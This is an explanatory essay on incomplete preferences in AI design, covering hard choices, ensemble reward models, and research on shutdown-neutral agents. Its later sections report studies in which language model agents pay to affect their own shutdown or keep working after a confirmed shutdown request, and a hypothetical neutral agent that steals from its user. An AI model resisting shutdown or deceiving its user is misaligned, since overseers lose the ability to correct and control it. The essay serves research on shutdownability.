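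Designers can't identify incomparable options from a system's uncertainty alone. If the system gives each of two options a 50% probability of being better, the options may be equal or incomparable, or the system may just lack information.

Wang describes three consequences for alignment. The first, "blockage", arises because many moral views don't assign exact weights to values. Suppose all the experts agreed on which values matter and that several weightings are permissible. They could be certain that a choice was hard, but an AI system that needs exact weights could not represent what they agreed on. This problem does not arise for pure utilitarianism or for theories with a strict order of priority.

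"Untrustworthiness" concerns how people react. We would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy, and we might hesitate to entrust such choices to a system that never finds one hard. This argument seems weaker because, as Wang acknowledges, people have long relied on ordinary software with the same limitation. Wang replies that the limitation matters more as systems become more general and people supervise them less.

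The remaining problem, "unreliability", is that training data may not show why a person chose one option over another. A person who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have talked herself into preferring it. Wang doubts that an "incomparable" button would help, because few people have a clear concept of incomparability and a small group of trained experts would not be representative. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment is a reason to be less pessimistic, because their participants seemed able to tell "the same" from "don't know". But cities and careers are harder to describe than gambles, so Wang may still be right about them.

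### An ensemble that has to agree

Wang proposes giving the AI system several reward models, each with slightly different weights, and letting it form a preference only when all of them agree. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury in which each juror holds one permissible ranking.

Suppose the weight on income can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The table compares this ensemble with a score that weighs both values equally and with a shortlist.

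| Offers | Single score | Shortlist | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | equal | keeps both | disagrees |
| A+ and B | A+ | keeps both | disagrees |
| A and C | A | keeps both | A |

The ensemble passes the small improvement test because its models still rank the options differently after A becomes A+. It also rules out C, which scores 3 on every weighting, because A scores at least 3.6. It can therefore describe someone who accepts some trade-offs and has no view about others, as the people in the kidney study seemed to.

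An ensemble of weightings is a set of utility functions, and the difficulty is finding the right set. If two different weightings both score a pair of jobs equally, the jobs must match on income and on free time. An ensemble therefore can't describe the second freelancer, who finds A and B exactly equal although they differ on both values. The designer needs a single weighting for her. So the designer has to know how wide a range of weights each person accepts, and forced choices are poor evidence of that range.

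Engineers already use ranges of weights in a method called robust optimisation. They assume that one weighting is correct but don't know which, whereas Wang assumes that no single weighting is correct. This affects what the assistant should do when its models disagree, because more data might identify the correct weighting only if there is one. Wang leaves open whether the ensemble would work in practice, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

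### Should an AI settle a hard choice?

When the ensemble disagrees, the assistant can ask the person, pick at random or try to resolve the choice, which Wang defines as forming a preference through deliberation. Sartre's student could do this by reconsidering what he cares about most, which would partly change who he is. Chang thinks that when the reasons that come from the world don't settle a choice, we can create a new reason to choose one option by committing ourselves to it.

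Wang thinks no current AI system can resolve a choice in this way. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but within a framework that people designed for human purposes. A more autonomous system may change its objectives in ways we don't want, and its decisions would be harder to interpret. We may also want to reserve some trade-offs for people, however capable the machines are.

Chang concludes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. Wang replies that waiting can defeat the purpose of automation and can be dangerous in a moving car. Picking at random is fast and takes little computation, but it may be inappropriate when a lot is at stake. It also breaks the link between a system's internal states and what it does, which matters if we ever want to hold AI systems accountable for their choices, though most philosophers doubt that we should. Wang does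 not take a position on whether to build systems that resolve hard choices.

The case for building AI systems that form preferences by deliberating is weakest when the assistant acts for one person. If it deliberated over the freelancer's offers and came to prefer A, the preference would be the assistant's, and she would still have none. Only she can commit herself to a career. The assistant can help by explaining the offers, and if she can't decide in time, tossing a coin at least avoids attributing to her a preference she doesn't have.

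Language models complicate Chang's claim that current AI design leaves no room for hard choices. Wang points out that an advanced model's answer to a question about Lisbon and Barcelona may well describe the choice as hard and explain each city's attractions. Wang regards this as role-play, because the model is predicting text and has no interest of its own in wine, weather or saving money. But if the model is used as an adviser, imitating human hesitation may be enough, provided it does so in the right cases.

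A language model may fill in missing preferences even when the gaps are explicit. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on rankings that may be incomplete, with questions whose correct answer may be "undetermined". It calls filling in a missing ranking "hallucination of certainty" and treats it as a key reasoning failure.

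### An agent with no preference about when it stops

It might be useful for an AI agent's own preferences to be incomplete. Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, and Elliott Thornley in 2024, proved that agents meeting a few innocuous-looking conditions, including completeness, will often have a reason to prevent or cause their own shutdown.

A trajectory is a possible course of an agent's operation, from start to shutdown. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, it must value them exactly equally. Any improvement to the long one would then give the agent a reason to stay on, and any improvement to the short one would give it a reason to seek shutdown. To keep the agent neutral, designers would have to keep the two exactly equal in value.

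Thornley proposes giving up completeness by designing an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Suppose the agent is writing a policy memo. It prefers a memo that scores 7 to one that scores 6 if both take 40,000 steps, but it has no preference between either of these and a memo that scores 10 after 60,000 steps. The three memos follow the same pattern as A+, A and B, except that no improvement to a memo would make the agent prefer it to one that takes a different number of steps. The freelancer, by contrast, would prefer A to B if A's free time rose above 6.

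"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. The agent prefers x to y if it would always choose x, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. This is the same "every time" rule used to infer the freelancer's preferences.

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley answers that real agents rarely choose outright how long they run before shutdown, because their actions only change the probability of each length. An agent with no preference between two lengths has no reason to spend resources changing their probabilities. Doing so would be like being content to toss a coin and then paying to bias it.

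*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests this with tasks such as writing a speech for a mayor. The agent can leave its chances of early shutdown alone, or it can spend effort on changing them and write a worse speech.

| | Shutdown after 60,000 steps | Shutdown after 110,000 steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% chance, scores 4 | 40% chance, scores 9 | 6.0 |
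| Change them | 30% chance, scores 3 | 70% chance, scores 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score will change the chances of each length. Thornley's agent compares only speeches of the same length. Interfering makes the speech worse at either length, so this agent leaves the chances alone. Thornley calls this neutrality.

The argument needs several further premises. One is that whenever the agent could resist shutdown, it could instead allow shutdown and do at least as well at every trajectory length and better at some. This premise can fail by accident, for example if the agent builds a factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Thornley also uses Negative Dominance to extend the lack of preference from trajectories to lotteries over them. Francis and Gustafsson reject that principle as a standard for rational people, but Thornley only needs trained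 agents to follow it, which experiments could check.

### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that settle on one length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, changed the reward so that repeating a length pays less. The agent plays the same small game many times, collecting coins before shutdown. On run i, a coin of value c earns

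λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one ten times in a row. On the next run, the formula multiplies rewards by 0.59 if it chooses the long one again and by 1.69 if it switches.

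The agent can't tell one run from another, so it can't alternate on purpose. Thornley and colleagues prove that it earns the most by choosing each length at random with equal probability and then collecting as much as it can for that length.

In the main experiment, the game lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. A coin worth 3 was available only in the longer game, and one worth 2 in the shorter game. Agents given an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button. Agents given the new reward pressed it about half the time and took the best available coin either way. On a measure of randomness from 0 (a fixed choice) to 1 (an even split), the ordinary agents averaged 0.20 and the new agents 0.99. The new agents collected 90% of what was available at the length they chose, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents.

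An even split doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are incomplete, because it could also come from a tie, and dividing by m makes the best outcome at each length equally rewarding. Thornley and colleagues therefore dropped this division in another game and varied one coin's value from a hundredth of the other's to a hundred times it. The randomness score stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, but an agent that chooses one length about 89% of the time also scores 0.5. They trained new agents for each value, so the experiment doesn't show that any single agent would keep choosing at random after one option improved.

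Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks and tested them on games they had not seen in training. The new agents scored 0.75 or 0.77 for randomness, depending on the training algorithm, while ordinary agents scored zero. To the researchers' surprise, the new agents also collected a larger share of the available coins, 74% compared with 64–67%. The ordinary agents did better on the games they had trained on, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from memorising those games.

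They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written tasks like the policy memo. The models then faced 500 new tasks of the same kind, and 500 like the mayor's speech, which they had not trained on. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
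| Average chance of paying to affect shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks where paying was the likelier answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The second and third rows matter most, because no one trained the models to avoid changing their chances of being shut down. Qwen fell from above 50% to below it, and Llama, already below 50%, fell further, as the theory predicts. If training had only made the models more random, both would have moved towards 50%.

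But a neutral model would never give anything up to affect shutdown, and Qwen still had a 30% probability of doing so. A developer who always used the model's most likely answer would hardly see the problem, but language models' answers are commonly sampled in proportion to their probability, and Qwen would then interfere in almost a third of tasks. Llama overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to affect shutdown even when doing so would have improved its work however long it ran. The models were also only answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary tasks, which is easier than behaving consistently over days of real work.

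### What neutrality costs

A neutral agent gives up good results. In the policy memo task, an agent that always takes the longer run scores 10, while one that splits evenly between the best short and best long runs averages 8.5. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this loss has no limit, because a neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins lie beyond it. The usefulness measure in these experiments does not capture this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done at the length it chose. Both teams chose that measure deliberately, since counting all coins would reward agents for preferring longer runs.

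Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in real use, where the agent affects only the probabilities of shutdown. A suitably trained neutral agent would then behave like a person who is certain that she can't affect when she will die. She might still save money and make plans, but she would also take reckless risks. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down first. The chance of early shutdown is 1% after honest work and 99% after theft, so honesty earns $100 on average and theft earns $3. The neutral agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early.

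Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty, since it won't resist. That is a fair reply if they notice the theft. But the threat of shutdown can't deter a neutral agent from misbehaving, so designers have to train out each kind of misbehaviour directly.

Thorstad also questions whether we need to accept this drawback. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its shutdown button, as long as everything else is the same. But if a person asks the agent to stop, the request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes has another reason to comply. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley intends neutrality as a safeguard for agents that turn out not to respect people's wishes, so Thorstad's argument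 affects how often we would need the safeguard but doesn't settle whether it works.

Recent tests suggest that asking an agent to shut down is not always enough. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into coding tasks and recorded sessions, and gave the agents a tool to check that a request was genuine. None of the seven models complied in every scenario. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of resistance, 11.7% in one set of tasks. Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, saying they had unfinished work. Thorstad cites earlier tests in which clearer instructions eliminated resistance in three leading models, and nothing in those tests or in ordinary coding comes close to a catastrophe. Still, wanting to finish a task is the kind of motive that neutrality should remove.

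Neutrality might also not last. Thornley's answer to money pumps is that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. That answer applies here, but so does Wentworth's worry that an agent might pick a plan at the start and then resist changes to it. The multiple-choice tasks can't show whether this happens, because each one ends after a single answer.

### Do language models have complete preferences already?

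Researchers have started to measure what language models prefer, mostly with forced choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compares 23 models by asking which of two states of the world they would prefer. Larger models chose more decisively and gave more consistent answers when the wording changed, which the paper interprets as "a form of emerging completeness". They also violated transitivity less often.

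An agent's decisiveness is a poor sign that its preferences are complete. If it can't rank A and B but always picks the one with the higher income, it looks decisive despite the gap in its preferences. An agent that finds A and B exactly equal and tosses a coin looks indecisive, although its preferences are complete.

A later paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fits one utility function to each of seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behave. The functions' accuracy also seems, at first, to support a single ranking. On average, they predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from fitting, and never less than 88.9% for any model and topic.

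High accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Utility Engineering* scores a prediction by whether it names the option that the model chooses more often. A single ranking of A+, then B, then A would get a perfect score for the freelancer, even though her preferences are incomplete, because it matches every choice she makes more than half the time.

A better test uses the probabilities themselves. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which the freelancer violates. All the models violated it to a significant degree on every dataset. A single ranking can't explain these violations if the noise is independent and of the same kind for every option. Several rankings predicted the models' choices better than one, which is consistent with the models having a set of utilities. But this doesn't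 establish incomparability, because a model could have one complete ranking that it applies less reliably when two options are very different, as in He and Natenzon's moderate utility.

Wang argues that no study has shown a language model identifying options as incomparable, and that choices alone can never clearly separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. The latter is plainly true of choices between only two options. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for instance, models had to answer "A" or "B" even when they could reason at length first, so they had no way to say that the options were incomparable. But the small improvement test, which uses a third option, can rule out equality.

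Language models are easier to test this way than people. An observer would need thousands of the freelancer's choices to tell 51.25% from 50%, but can often read a model's probabilities directly, as Cullen and colleagues did. Suppose the probability of taking A over B is exactly 50% and stays there when A becomes A+. Under moderate utility it would rise at least slightly, so the model either has a gap or ignores small differences. Adding B+ would distinguish those two explanations. A slight rise would be ambiguous, because a random weight and an unreliable ranking would each produce one.

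The observer would also have to present each pair in both orders. A model that always picks the first option will seem to split evenly between the options without having compared them. Letting models answer "equal" or "can't compare" would make the test more informative, but a model can learn those phrases from people. The answers would count as evidence only if they matched the model's choices after one option was slightly improved.
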